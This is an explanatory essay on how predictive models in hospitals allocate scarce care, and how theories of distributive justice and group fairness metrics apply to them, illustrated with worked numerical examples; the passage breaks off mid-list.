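# Distributive justice as a test of health algorithms: equity, representation and accountability

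## How does a predictive model decide who gets care?

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy about who should get which goods and bear which burdens when there is not enough for everyone. Health care raises this problem daily. A hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds, a transplant service has fewer organs than patients, and a nurse cannot sit with two patients at once. Health systems increasingly use predictive models to help decide who gets a scan, a nurse's attention, an organ or an insurer's approval. A predictive model is a formula or program that uses recorded data to estimate something unknown about a patient, such as the risk of dying within a year.

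Such models are now ordinary equipment in American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, put the share of hospitals with predictive AI in their electronic records at 71% in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. The spread is uneven: 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had such tools, against 37% of independent ones. (Only about half the hospitals answered the survey; the authors weighted the replies to make up for the rest.)

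### From record to service

A hospital might want early warning of patients who are getting worse. Its developers first choose a target, which is the outcome the model will predict, such as death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They gather past patients' records, including measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and what happened to each patient. From these records, the program learns a formula linking the measurements to the target. For a new patient, the formula gives a score, such as an 18% risk. The hospital also sets a threshold, the score above which a patient gets the service. If the threshold is 10%, a nurse comes to this patient's bedside. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) writes the score as S = f(X), where X is the patient's features and S estimates the outcome Y. The decision D is positive when S exceeds the threshold.

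Using a model to allocate care involves two tasks, predicting what will happen to a patient and deciding who gets what. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, call these the prediction task and the decision task. They describe the decision task as the search for a distribution rule, which gives a person a certain amount of the resource if and only if that person has a certain attribute. The model is needed only because the attribute is often unknown when the decision must be made. Even with a perfectly accurate list of risks, a hospital could send its nurses to different patients depending on its rule: those at highest risk, those a visit would help most, or those drawn by lot from everyone above 10%.

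Kuppler and colleagues conclude that moral questions should be settled mostly in the distribution rule, and that the model should describe the world as it is, injustices included. Their running example is a job centre. If discrimination keeps women out of work for longer, a model adjusted to predict equal unemployment for men and women hides the fact that would justify giving women more help. This seems right, but in medicine the decision can change the outcome the model predicted. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, and their doctors therefore withhold it. The patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) identified harmful self-fulfilling prophecies of this sort in models whose measured performance stayed good after hospitals had begun to use them.

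### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients are on the wards and 100 of them will deteriorate. The model flags 150 patients and is right about 80.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are false negatives, patients who will deteriorate without a warning. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 830 of 900, or 92%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 150, or 53%.

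Different people need different figures. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity start from an outcome that nobody knows yet when the alert sounds, while positive predictive value starts from the alert. A nurse called to a bedside wants to know the positive predictive value, the 53% chance that this patient is in trouble, whereas a patient who is about to deteriorate would want to know the sensitivity, the 80% chance that somebody will come. Plain accuracy is less useful to either of them. The model classifies 910 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a model that never flagged anybody would get 900 right.

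A predicted risk of 18% is accurate only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the actual ones. If the model gives 50 of the patients a score of 20%, about ten of them should go on to deteriorate, and the predicted risks of all 1,000 patients should add up to about 100, the number who deteriorate. A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error halved every score, the order of the patients would not change, but a patient with a true risk of 18% would be given a score of 9% and fall below the 10% threshold. Smaller calibration errors are fairly common. When Van Calster and colleagues checked a well-regarded model for ovarian tumours on 894 women, they found 23% more cancers than the model had predicted.

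Suppose the hospital keeps the same model but lowers the threshold until it flags 250 patients, 90 of them correctly. Sensitivity rises to 90%, while specificity falls to 82% and positive predictive value to 36%. Ten more patients get help in time, and nurses make 90 more visits to people who did not need one.

The same trade-off occurs on a larger scale in real hospital wards. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores over 362,926 hospital stays in the north-eastern United States. One was the National Early Warning Score, a points score that staff can work out without a computer. With the threshold at 5 points, it flagged 31.8% of stays and caught 84.2% of the deteriorations. At 7 points, it flagged 14.2% and caught 67.3%. (Two of the authors have a financial stake in a rival score, which performed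 best in the comparison, but that has little bearing on how this one behaves at two settings.) The lower threshold caught 2,817 more deteriorations but produced 63,810 more alerts, so only about one in 23 of the additional stays flagged ended in deterioration. As Edelson and colleagues note, staff come to ignore a score that raises too many false alarms, and each needless alert can draw nurses and beds away from somebody sicker.

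Any risk threshold implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one deterioration. Let *p* be a patient's risk, *B* the benefit of reaching someone who is about to deteriorate, and *H* the harm of a needless visit. A visit does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H* or, equivalently, when the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) exceed *H*/*B*. At a threshold of 10% the odds are one to nine, so a hospital that picks 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case, even if nobody there has put it that way. In the ovarian example, the needless intervention is major surgery, and researchers who consulted clinicians in different countries found reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and one using 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers. A better model would not close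 that gap, because it comes from differences in how people weigh an unnecessary operation against a missed cancer.

### Scarce goods and decisions about one patient

The calculation just given assumes that a visit to one patient takes nothing from another, which is roughly true for some services. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, sort seven well-known health algorithms by whether the resource they help allocate is scarce. Lung cancer risk models are in the group whose resource is plentiful. A scan costs money, takes time, causes worry and may lead to an unnecessary invasive biopsy. The recommended threshold of 2% is meant to mark the risk at which the expected benefits and drawbacks of screening are equal. A doctor can judge whether one patient is above that threshold without knowing anything about other patients. The same is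 true of deciding whether to start a patient on a cholesterol-lowering drug.

Kuppler and colleagues call a resource such as a donated kidney scarce, because there may be too little of it to meet everyone's needs, and rivalrous, because what one person receives is no longer available to anyone else. Coots and colleagues put transplants in this class, along with specialist care for heart failure and places in nurse-led programmes for people with complex illnesses. For these resources, capacity sets the threshold instead of the balance of harm and benefit. If the wards in the worked example have enough nurses for only 60 visits, the threshold is the sixtieth-highest score, and anything that moves one patient above it moves another below it.

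Errors in the two kinds of decision therefore harm different people. When a screening model overstates someone's risk, the harm falls mainly on that person, who has an unnecessary scan and perhaps a biopsy. Overstating someone's claim to a kidney instead harms the next person in line, who will probably never find out. The same formula can be used for both kinds of decision. Doctors use the equation that estimates kidney function to diagnose disease and choose drugs, where supply is not a constraint, and also to judge who needs a transplant. Which kind a decision is also depends on budgets, because scans are scarce where there are too few scanners.

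### Where value judgements enter a model

In *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice*, Webb (2025) argues that a theory of justice should examine the prediction itself as well as the threshold and the distribution rule, because prediction is not a purely technical matter. Webb identifies four aspects of a model's design and use that bear on justice: what it predicts, the setting in which people use it, its inputs, and who is included in its datasets.

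The outcome a model is trained to predict determines what counts as a claim on care. Models that predict death within 24 hours, years of life gained or future medical bills would each rank a different patient first. One widely used American score predicted cost as a stand-in for need, and it ranked white patients above Black patients who were sicker.

A model's setting includes who has it, who acts on its output, and what care they can then offer. Gao and colleagues mention that fewer than a fifth of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner, so even an excellent program for reading CT images would not help most patients when they arrive at the other departments. *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease* reports interviews about a model for finding blocked leg arteries. One of the technical staff thought a model's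 design could be equitable, but that someone would still have to consider whether the service behind it was.

Inputs are the facts about a patient that the model uses. A clinician in the same interviews complained that records and insurance claims leave out social circumstances, which may be what prevents a patient from recovering. Gao and colleagues report that measurements that should be in the records are also missing more often for patients on low incomes, partly because those patients have had less access to care. There is a separate dispute about whether race should be an input.

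A model learns from the people in its training data, and its developers check it on the people in its test data. Most of the data for genetic studies come from people of European ancestry, and risk scores based on these data often work less well for everyone else. Test data can have similar gaps. Gao and colleagues cite public test sets for skin-disease software that contain no biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, so the software could pass the test without its developer learning whether it finds those cancers.

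The choice of target does little to disturb the split between prediction and decision, since Kuppler and colleagues already count it as part of the decision task. The datasets are harder to assign to one task or the other. Kuppler and colleagues hold that everyone should face the same chance of a wrong prediction, whatever their claim on the resource. But finding and measuring more patients from a small or neglected group costs money that could have gone to care, so how far to pursue equal accuracy is also a question about how to distribute resources.

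### Equality, equity, representation and accountability

Four words recur in these disputes, and people often use them loosely. The first is equality, which means giving groups or persons the same treatment, the same rates or the same results, where a group is a set of people who share a trait such as race, sex, age or income. These kinds of equality can conflict. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients come from a poor district and account for 70 of the 100 deteriorations. Giving each half 75 visits would be equal, but so would applying a single threshold to everybody, which would send most of the visits to the poor district.

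Equity means distributing care so that unfair differences in health shrink, and it can require unequal treatment. If patients from a poor district deteriorate more often because they could not see a doctor sooner, a hospital pursuing equity might send them a nurse at a lower predicted risk than it requires for other patients. Someone has to decide which differences are unfair and, when there are too few nurses, which other patients should go without one.

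Representation can mean that a group is present in the data a model learns from, or that the group has a say in the model's design and use. A hospital can achieve the first by collecting more records, without asking patients for their opinions.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to give reasons for a decision, hear appeals and bear the consequences of errors. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of the hospitals using predictive AI named several bodies as accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated committee or the heads of departments. Sharing this responsibility may well improve the evaluation, but a patient who has been wrongly passed over needs someone who will answer for the decision itself, and having several accountable bodies might make that person harder to find.

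The medical ethics of treating a single patient, built around consent and the duty to do no harm, gives limited help in deciding which of two patients should get the nurse. Computer scientists have produced more than two dozen definitions of fairness, by Gao and colleagues' count, most of them from outside health care. Kuppler and colleagues trace the usual ones to anti-discrimination law. These definitions test whether people who differ only in a trait such as sex or ethnicity get the same decisions with the same chance of error, but they don't address how much anyone should get. Webb likewise finds that work on algorithmic fairness in health care is much more developed than work on distributive justice, although Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues proposed in 2018 that developers build principles of distributive justice into their models.

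Health services have long rationed care by rules that conflict. Harvard Medical School's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* gives three American examples: livers go to the sickest patients first, kidney allocation favours those who have waited longest, and emergency departments take urgent cases first and then everyone else in order of arrival. Applying the liver rule requires an accurate forecast of death within three months, but that forecast is irrelevant to rules based on waiting time or order of arrival. It also cannot show which rule is right, which is a question for theories of distributive justice.

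## What do theories of justice say about who should get care?

Suppose a hospital has one course of a treatment and three patients who could use it. Without it, Ana has 1 year of good health left, Ben has 6 and Cy has 3. The treatment would add 2 years for Ana, 5 for Ben and 4 for Cy. A model has predicted all six numbers, and we assume for now that they are exactly right.

| Who gets the treatment | Ana's years | Ben's years | Cy's years | Total | Gap between most and fewest |
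|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Ana | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Cy | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 6 |

None of the three owns the treatment or has done anything to earn it. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) also sets aside ownership and desert to ask only which distribution would be better. Robert Nozick rejected that question because he thought most goods already belong to particular people and are not up for distribution. His objection is stronger against taxing someone's wages than against a hospital choosing among its own patients.

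### Maximising years of life

Utilitarians aim for the greatest total benefit, so they would treat Ben. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) point out that people have measured medical benefit in lives saved, years of life, or quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which multiply each year by a rating of the person's health during it. The case for maximising benefit is strong. A year counts the same whoever lives it, so the rich and well-connected get no preference, and treating Ana instead of Ben gives up three years of life.

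On this view a model's accuracy matters a great deal, and Rueda and colleagues accept that anyone who judges justice by outcomes will usually rank accuracy above explainability. If the model overstated Cy's gain by two years, the hospital would treat Cy instead of Ben, and a year of life would be lost.

The main objection to maximising total QALYs is that it ignores how they are distributed. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compare treating appendicitis, which gives many QALYs to a few people, with capping teeth, which gives a small benefit to a great many. Both can produce the same total, and someone maximising QALYs would then have no reason to prefer saving the people with appendicitis.

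The quality ratings can also disadvantage disabled people. Persad and colleagues cite a British rating that counted ten years with moderately impaired mobility as 8.5 healthy ones, and a World Health Organization measure that counted a year with blindness as roughly 0.6 of a healthy year. If Ben were blind, the World Health Organization measure would count his five extra years as three, and the treatment would go to Cy. Yet a person who has adapted to a disability may value another year of life as much as anyone else.

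### Equality and the worst-off

A strict egalitarian would treat Ana, because that leaves the smallest gap. Kuppler and colleagues trace the argument for equal shares to people's equal moral worth. On this view, equal shares stand unless someone who wants more can give the others a reason they could accept. The health economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff applied this idea directly to health, with some qualifications. In its simplest form, the idea makes every avoidable inequality in health unjust.

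Justice does not seem to require that everyone be equally healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008) gives the example of life expectancy in the United States, which in 2018 was 81.2 years for women and 76.2 for men. Few people regard this gap as an injustice to men. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that health is only one part of a good life, so the less healthy of two people may be better off overall if they have more friends or have accomplished more. The levelling-down objection is that equality can also be achieved by making healthy people sicker.

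Parfit separates two beliefs that egalitarians often fail to distinguish. Some think it is bad in itself for one person to be worse off than another, whatever the cause. Others object only when somebody has treated people unequally without good reason. Someone with the second belief would not object to Ana's bad luck in falling ill, but would object if the hospital refused to consider her. Since the treatment cannot be divided, the hospital could treat all three equally by drawing lots. Each would have a one in three chance, and the average gain would be 3⅔ years, compared with 5 years if the hospital always treated Ben.

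The American philosopher John Rawls allowed more inequality than this. His difference principle permits unequal shares as long as they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. High pay for surgeons is acceptable, for instance, if it draws people into surgery and the worst-off gain from that. Rawls argued that people choosing rules for their society without knowing their own place in it would choose this one, because any of them might turn out to be among the worst-off. If the hospital applied the rule to its three patients, it would treat Ana, because only that choice leaves everyone with at least 3 years.

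The difference principle would still require treating Ana if she stood to gain one month and Ben still stood to gain five years. This is the main difficulty with applying it at the bedside, and Rawls did not propose doing so. As Persad and colleagues note, he thought such absolute priorities suited the principles that govern basic rights, opportunities and income, but not the allocation of particular resources.

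### Priority without comparison

Under Parfit's priority view, the concern for people like Ana remains, but larger gains to others can outweigh it. In his words, "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." This can sound like egalitarianism, so Parfit explains the difference with an analogy. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but not because other people live lower down. Similarly, a benefit to Ana matters more because she has so little time left, and it would matter just as much if Ben and Cy did not exist. Someone who holds this view sees nothing good in making Ben sicker, so the levelling-down objection does not apply.

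The view needs a rule for how quickly the importance of a benefit declines as its recipient becomes better off. Suppose the moral value of a patient's years is their square root. The gains are then:

- Ana: √3 − √1 = 0.73
- Ben: √11 − √6 = 0.87
- Cy: √7 − √3 = 0.91

Cy gets the treatment. Parfit assumes that each added unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it, but has less moral importance than the one before. The square root therefore does not mean that Ben would enjoy an extra year less than Ana would.

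The priority view does not require a square root, however. With logarithms, which give more weight to the worse off, the gains are 1.10 for Ana, 0.61 for Ben and 0.85 for Cy, so Ana comes first. A curve close enough to a straight line would favour Ben. Each of the three patients therefore comes first under some version of the priority view. Parfit acknowledges that the view does not settle how much priority to give, and that people must use their judgement.

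Kuppler and colleagues also worry that small benefits to many well-off people can together outweigh a large benefit to one badly-off person. With square roots, an extra month for each of 71 people who already have 16 years left would count for slightly more than Ana's two years. Some people will accept that result because 71 months is nearly six years of life, but others will think that no number of single months should outweigh Ana's two years.

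### Having enough

Defenders of the sufficiency view think everyone should have enough, and they do not object to inequality above that level. The view is appealing when applied to money, because the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire seems unimportant compared with the gap between either of them and someone who cannot buy food. In health, the view fits the idea of a guaranteed minimum of care.

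Suppose that 5 years counts as enough. Ben already has that. Ana cannot reach it even with treatment, but Cy can, so treating Cy brings the most people up to the floor. Another way to apply the view is to add up how far people fall short of the floor. Ana and Cy then tie, because treating either of them leaves a total shortfall of 4 years.

The bigger problem for the sufficiency view is where to set the threshold. If it is 3 years, the treatment goes to Ana, because Cy already reaches it. If it is 8 years, the treatment goes to Ben, the only patient who can reach it. Kuppler and colleagues list the arbitrariness of the threshold among the standard objections, along with the fact that the smallest gain below it outweighs the largest gain above it. Unless a hospital has an independent argument for its threshold, adopting the sufficiency view hardly narrows the choice of patient.

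### Luck and choice

None of these rules takes account of how the patients became ill. Luck egalitarians think the cause should matter. They distinguish brute luck, such as a person's genes or family, from option luck, the result of a risk that the person knowingly took and could have declined. On this view, only inequalities due to brute luck are unjust. If Ana has an inherited disease and Cy became ill through smoking, Ana has a claim that Cy lacks. She would have this claim even if nobody had caused her disease and no doctor could have prevented it.

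Luck egalitarianism is attractive because it combines equality with responsibility. Nobody chooses their genes, and it can seem unfair to make careful people pay for reckless ones. But the theory is harsh on people who brought their troubles on themselves, whom its critics call negligent victims. Elizabeth Anderson and others argued that abandoning these people is deeply disrespectful and marks them out as lesser citizens.

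Luck egalitarianism is also hard to apply in health because a patient's record shows that he smoked but rarely how free he was not to. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, describe a model that an American insurer might use to set premiums or decide who can join a subsidised care programme. The model does not use race or sex, but it penalises applicants for smoking, which it treats as a choice. Smoking is especially common among people living in harsh conditions, who already have trouble getting treatment, so the model would widen disparities despite appearing neutral. A consistent luck egalitarian could fairly reply that these people's smoking is partly brute luck and that the insurer has misapplied the theory. But to apply it correctly, the insurer would need to measure how freely each person chose to smoke, and nobody has a way to do that.

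### What should people have fair shares of?

Some of the deepest disagreements are about whether years of life, the good considered so far, are the right thing to measure. Rawls's theory dealt with income, rights and opportunities, and assumed for simplicity that everybody functions normally over a normal lifespan. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected that a sick or disabled person cannot turn a given income into as much well-being as a healthy person can.

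Norman Daniels extended Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* sets out the argument. Health is normal functioning, roughly the absence of disease or disability, and losing it reduces the range of lives a person can reasonably choose among. Medical care, public health measures and decent living conditions all help to preserve normal functioning. If a society has a duty to protect its members' opportunities, then it has a duty to protect their normal functioning, which includes giving everyone access to a reasonable set of treatments. Rawls mostly had access to jobs and offices in mind. Daniels widens opportunity to cover plans of life in general, a change Rawls seems to have accepted.

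Daniels's argument explains why health care might deserve more protection than most things people buy. But Michael Marmot's Whitehall studies of British civil servants found that health worsened with each step down the ranks, even though they all had free care from the National Health Service. Perhaps, then, a society that wants to protect health should spend less on medicine and more on the conditions that keep people well. Daniels can accept some of that, because the duty he describes is to protect functioning by whatever means work. Even if a society shares out good housing and decent jobs fairly, some people will still fall ill and need treatment.

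The principle is much less help in choosing among Ana, Ben and Cy, because all three have lost normal functioning and so have a claim. Daniels calls the remaining choices "unsolved rationing problems": how much priority the sickest should get over people who would benefit more, and when modest benefits to many should outweigh a large benefit to a few. He thinks reasonable people will keep disagreeing about these, so he turns to fair procedures for an answer.

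Sen himself proposes looking at capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. A wheelchair user and a runner with equal incomes have unequal capabilities if the buildings around them have only stairs. Sen did not turn the idea into a full set of principles for distribution, so it gives a hospital more guidance on what to measure than on whom to treat. In Ana's case, the hospital would measure what she could do with her two years as well as how many years she would get.

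On Anderson's relational view, the point of equality is a society in which people treat one another as equals and no one is dominated. Goods matter because people need enough of them to take part, but she doubts that distributing them is the main aim. She might have no preference among the three patients, but she would object to some ways of choosing between them. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle rationed dialysis machines partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. Critics remarked that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Even patients who got a machine had to submit to a judgement of their worth as citizens.

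### Ages and fair innings

Now suppose Ana is 80, Ben is 60 and Cy is 30. Without treatment, they would die at 81, 66 and 33. A utilitarian who counts years gained would still treat Ben, but the other answers may change because it is no longer obvious who is worst off. Ana has the least time left but has had the longest life.

The fair innings argument, named after a batter's turn in cricket, is that everybody should have the chance of a normal lifespan, and that people who have already had one have a weaker claim to more. The health economist Alan Williams proposed ranking patients by how far short of a normal lifespan they would fall if left untreated. If a normal lifespan is 70 years, Cy would fall 37 years short and Ben 4 years short, while Ana has already passed it by ten years. Cy therefore gets the treatment. Ana comes last, although an egalitarian looking only at the future would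 have put her first. The result under the priority view also changes if we take logarithms of the whole lifespan instead of the years remaining. Cy's gain is then the largest and Ana's the smallest.

Persad and colleagues think that favouring the young is not simply prejudice against the old, because everyone who is now 65 was once 25. Such a rule therefore treats people alike over their whole lives, unlike a rule that favoured one race or sex. Daniels makes a related argument that prudent people planning their own care would put more of the life-saving treatment into their earlier years, to improve their chances of growing old.

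These arguments depend on judging people's lives as a whole, which Parfit shows can have strange results. He imagines a choice between relieving a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would rather have the holiday than the relief. If we judge by whole lives, the holidays should come first. Many people would treat the pain anyway, and Parfit does not think this absurd. Fair innings seems more convincing for extending life than for relieving suffering, since it would be hard to defend denying Ana painkillers because she had already had a long life.

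### Combining the principles

Persad and colleagues surveyed eight simple principles for allocating scarce, life-saving treatments and judged that none was adequate alone. Applying these principles to the three patients, with their ages, gives the following results.

| Principle | Who gets the treatment | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Anyone, with equal chances | Include |
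| First come, first served | Whoever arrived first | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Ana | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Cy | Include |
| Save the most lives | No difference, with one dose | Include |
| Most years of life gained | Ben | Include |
| Usefulness to others in future | Depends on their work | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Reward for past service | Depends on their past | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

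The two exclusions are perhaps surprising, since hospitals use both rules all the time. First come, first served favours people who hear about a treatment early, travel easily and can wait without losing a job, even though it looks like a lottery. The objection to treating the sickest first is that how ill somebody is today is arbitrary when the shortage is permanent. In two years Cy will have one year left, as Ana does now. A hospital that treats Ana because she is sicker assumes that another dose will turn up for Cy.

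Persad and colleagues recommend the complete lives system instead of any single rule. It combines treating the youngest first, expected years gained, saving the most lives, lotteries between similar patients and, in emergencies, usefulness to others. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority. Adolescents come before infants because they have formed plans and received years of education and care that an early death would waste. Persad and colleagues propose the system for resources such as donor hearts and pandemic vaccines, and think it is too early to run health care as a whole this way.

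It is unclear whom this system would treat here. Cy is 30, close to the age that gets the highest priority. But the system also gives lower priority to young patients who cannot expect a complete life, and Cy would die at 37 even with treatment, whereas Ben would reach 71. The paper calls the system "not an algorithm, but a framework" and gives no weights for settling such a conflict, so a hospital that wanted a computer to rank its patients would have to supply them.

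### More than the absence of bias

People who build medical models have mostly approached fairness differently. *Beyond bias and discrimination* argues that the technical literature treats fairness as non-discrimination, and non-discrimination as the absence of bias. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) still defines fairness in AI as "absence of AI bias", although it also mentions using AI to advance health equity.

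That definition does not settle which of the three patients the hospital should treat, even though the model in the example makes no errors for any group.

Giovanola and Tiribelli propose that a fair model must meet three further demands. The first two are Rawls's fair equality of opportunity and his difference principle, which together require real chances for everyone and special attention to the worst-off. The third is the philosopher Rainer Forst's right to justification, which entitles people subject to a decision to ask for reasons and contest them. All three rest on respect for people, both as equals and as individuals with particular needs.

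They conclude that a model should often keep traits such as age, sex and race, so that a health service can see who may need extra help. The service should provide that help only if the patient asks for it. An elderly person filling in an online application form may not need assistance, and could reasonably resent a program that assumed they did. Patients should also be able to see and correct the profile a model has assigned to them.

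Their criticism of the narrow definition is convincing, but their alternative is incomplete because they do not say what to do when their principles conflict with each other or with the aim of saving more lives. Unless it is limited, the difference principle still favours Ana's month over Ben's five years. Waiting for patients to ask for help may also miss those who need it most, since they may be the least likely to ask.

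Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, also think that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. They defend models that work better for traditionally disadvantaged groups than for others. Such models are unfair by standard measures but could help reduce health inequalities.

### Why no theory has won

Each theory looks clearly right in one case and clearly wrong in another. Treating Ben seems mistaken to many people when Ana is about to die, but so does treating Ana when she would gain only a month. Most people therefore hold several principles and have to weigh them against each other. Parfit gives an example with levels of well-being. Most people who value both equality and total benefit would prefer a world with half at 199 and half at 200 to one with everybody at 150, but they would prefer everybody at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200.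 If the worse-off half were somewhere between 120 and 150, Parfit thinks they might find it hard to say which world was better, and he knows of no principle that determines the answer.

A model's designer cannot leave the weights open in this way, because a program that ranks patients has to put one of them first. The outcome the model predicts also limits which rules a hospital can apply. Ranking patients by how long they will live untreated requires only that one number for each patient. Maximising the years of life gained requires an estimate of the years that treatment would add. The priority view requires both numbers, plus a curve that gives more weight to benefits for worse-off patients. A hospital that buys only a model of untreated survival cannot apply the other two rules.

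Different theories of justice sometimes lead to the same decision. If the treatment would give Ana six more years and we ignore the patients' ages, utilitarians, strict egalitarians and defenders of the priority view would all give it to her. A designer can run several rules on past patients' records to see how often the results differ, then refer those cases to whoever has the authority to choose.

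Under the priority view, a tiny change in the formula can decide who gets treated. A hospital might value each patient's remaining years by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, where a lower power means more concern for the worse off. In the original example, Ben gets the treatment if the power is 0.60, but Cy gets it if the power is 0.59. No theory of justice is precise enough to justify one figure over the other.

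## How are these theories turned into tests of a model?

In the example of Ana, Ben and Cy, we knew how each would fare with and without treatment. A hospital checking a real model knows only how past patients fared after the care they got, so it usually compares groups instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that such comparisons rest on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The tests in use differ mainly in which patients count as alike.

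Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, drew three tests from distributive justice: equal outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation. In the formulas below, A is a patient's group, Y = 1 means the patient has the condition, and D = 1 means the model flags the patient. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the model's sensitivity in group a, the probability that it flags a patient in that group who has the condition.

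### Outcomes, performance and allocation

Equal outcomes concerns patients' health once a hospital uses the model. The weak form requires the average health gain, E(H − H₀ | A = a), to be about the same in every group, where H is health with the model and H₀ is health without it. The strong form requires every group to gain and the health gap between groups to shrink.

Suppose 60 in every 1,000 people die each year in a poor district and 40 in a rich one. A model that prevents ten of these deaths in each district passes the weak form but leaves the gap at 20. If it instead prevents 15 in the poor district and five in the rich one, the gap falls to ten. The model then passes the strong form, but the benefits are no longer equal, so the strong form is a different requirement and not just a stricter one.

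Rajkomar and colleagues call equal outcomes the most critical part of fairness, but they admit that it is hard to know in advance whom a new tool will help. A hospital can check the other two tests on past records. Equal performance has three common versions:

- Equal sensitivity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)
- Equal sensitivity and specificity: the same, and also P(D = 0 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 0, A = b)
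- Equal positive predictive value: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Computer scientists call these equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Rajkomar and colleagues choose between them by asking which error causes more harm. If a ward alarm misses more Black patients who are getting worse, those patients lose their chance of rescue, so sensitivity should be equal. If a false alarm leads to harm, such as an unnecessary biopsy, specificity matters more. If alerts about one group are usually wrong, staff may learn to ignore them for that group, which is a reason to want equal positive predictive value.

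A model that performs equally well across groups can still lead to unequal outcomes, because the treatment that follows an alert may work less well in a group that researchers have seldom studied. Doctors can also make up for a poor model by watching some patients more closely.

Equal allocation, or demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group, P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), whether or not the flags are correct. A hospital might first adjust for relevant differences between the groups, such as other illnesses, but someone has to decide which differences are relevant.

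Accuracy is a misleading standard when the records reflect unfair treatment. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that decides which patients with chest pain need an immediate call to the heart catheterisation team. If doctors used to send too few Black women for the procedure, a model that matched the records perfectly would also call the team for too few of them. A lower threshold for Black women would equalise the rate of calls, but it might not improve their health, because some of the extra calls would be needless and doctors might disregard others.

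In a second case, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospital wanted to predict which inpatients could go home soonest, so that case managers could prevent delays for them. Living in a poor or mostly Black neighbourhood can predict a longer stay, so even a perfectly accurate model might have directed the extra help to richer, mostly white patients.

### Why one model cannot pass every test

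Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the illness is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |
| Ill among those not flagged | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |

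The model passes on equal sensitivity and specificity. It fails equal allocation, since it flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B, and it fails equal positive predictive value by 20 percentage points. Both failures come from group B's lower rate of illness, rather than from poor design for either group. Because group B has fewer ill people and more healthy people, the model makes fewer correct flags and more mistaken ones there.

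The link between the figures is easiest to see in odds. If *p* is the share of a group who are ill, then

odds that a flagged person is ill = *p*/(1 − *p*) × sensitivity/(1 − specificity).

The last fraction is 8 in both groups. The odds of illness before a flag are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B, so after a flag they are 8 to 4 in group A and 8 to 9 in group B. When the two groups have equal sensitivity and specificity, their positive predictive values can match only if *p* is also the same in both groups, or if there are no true positives or no false positives.

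Rajkomar and colleagues list three conflicts of this kind, citing work by Alexandra Chouldechova, and write that no model can satisfy both sides of any of them. That is too strong as it stands. The conflicts need the groups' rates of illness to differ, and the main one also needs prediction to be imperfect. The arithmetic gives the exact conditions:

- **Equal sensitivity and specificity, with equal positive and negative predictive values.** (Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are healthy.) If the rates of illness differ, this is possible only for a model that is always right or, absurdly, always wrong.
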